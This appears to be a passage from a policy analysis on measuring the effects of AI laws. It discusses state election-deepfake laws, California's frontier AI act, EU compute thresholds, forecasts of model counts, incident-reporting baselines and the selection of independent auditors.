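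One test of regulation comes from the 26 American states that passed laws between 2019 and 2025 banning deceptive AI-generated campaign material or requiring a label on it. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and social media posts from a sample of 12,977 candidates and used detection software to estimate how much of the content was AI-generated. They compared candidates running under a law with candidates in the same state before the law and with candidates elsewhere in the same year.

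Gueorguieva and colleagues found no clear association between the laws and the amount of AI content across all offices. Federal candidates used slightly less AI content under a law, with a difference of −0.035 on the study's scale (95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.005). The difference for state candidates was −0.026 (−0.076 to 0.024). The researchers describe the association as confined to federal candidates, but the interval for state candidates includes the federal estimate, so the laws may well have affected both groups equally. The total amount of AI content is also a poor measure of the laws' effect, because they mostly target deceptive material and could have stopped every fake video without noticeably changing the total. The researchers explicitly do not claim that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

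The laws on frontier AI developers also start at different dates, with California's taking effect a year before those of New York and Illinois, but they all cover the same few companies. A developer is unlikely to train separate models for California and New York, and a safety framework published for one state can be read in all the others. By the time New York's law takes effect, California's will already have affected every large American developer. A comparison based on the different start dates could therefore show at most what New York's law adds to California's.

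Smaller developers are a poor comparison group because they have different models and customers and may copy the large developers. Comparing each company with its own past would require accounting for everything else that changed, including the attacks of 2026. The companies had also begun to act before the law required it. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so counting frameworks would mean crediting California's law for documents that already existed.

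Compute thresholds may allow another kind of comparison, called a regression discontinuity design. If the pass mark in an exam is 50, for example, students who score 49 and 51 are very similar, so differences in their later careers probably result from passing or failing. The design needs many students close to the pass mark, and it fails if students can choose their exact scores.

AI models meet neither condition. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Only six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, and all six came out before the EU's duties began. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold but might be above it. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from test scores. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known figures. The method put the Chinese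 model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

Developers can also choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stop at 0.9 × 10²⁵ to avoid the duties, so models just below the threshold might come disproportionately from companies that dislike regulation. A cluster of models there would be evidence that the threshold changes behaviour, but not that the models had become safer.

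### What to record before the results are in

Forecasts are most useful if people make them before a rule takes effect. In April 2025, four months before the EU's duties began, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. If the count turns out to be 60, developers may have avoided the threshold, as Kumar and Manning thought possible, or the total supply of compute may have grown more slowly than they expected.

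Their forecast can help separate these explanations because they showed the steps behind it. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. If those assumptions hold but few models cross the threshold, avoidance becomes a more likely explanation. Forecasters could also predict the number of serious incidents with and without a law. They could only ever test one of the two predictions, but a large error in it would be a reason to distrust the other.

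California could get regular forecasts from AI companies. Large developers must send the state a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Officials could compare these assessments with later incidents to see which companies had recognised their risks.

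Lawmakers should also write down in advance what would count as success. Otherwise supporters of a law can credit it with preventing harm if reported incidents fall, and with better detection if they rise. A better measure for a reporting duty is the share of serious incidents that the state first learns about from the developer, rather than from victims or the press. A law should fail this test if the state still learns about most serious incidents from other sources.

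Incident counts need a baseline, and California has no official count from before its reporting duty began. It could ask developers for their internal records from 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times, the annual reports the state plans to publish from 2027 will combine incidents and leave out companies' names. Outside researchers will therefore be unable to compare developers unless the state gives them more detailed data.

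The definition of an incident may also change. According to CalMatters, the present law covers only incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. In November 2026 a panel of experts appointed by Newsom recommended covering more incidents and cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A broader definition would give the state more information but could make the figures misleading. Suppose companies report four incidents under the old definition and twenty the next year under the new one, but only three of the twenty would have met the old definition. The total would rise fivefold even though the kind of incident counted before had become rarer. Officials can avoid this problem by recording, for several years, whether each incident meets the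 old definition.

The same panel suggested that state officials could assign auditors to evaluations, so that AI companies would no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of the auditing organisation METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Officials could choose auditors at random for some evaluations, let companies choose for the rest, and test whether the auditors companies choose report fewer problems. This could work even with very few developers, because each needs many evaluations.
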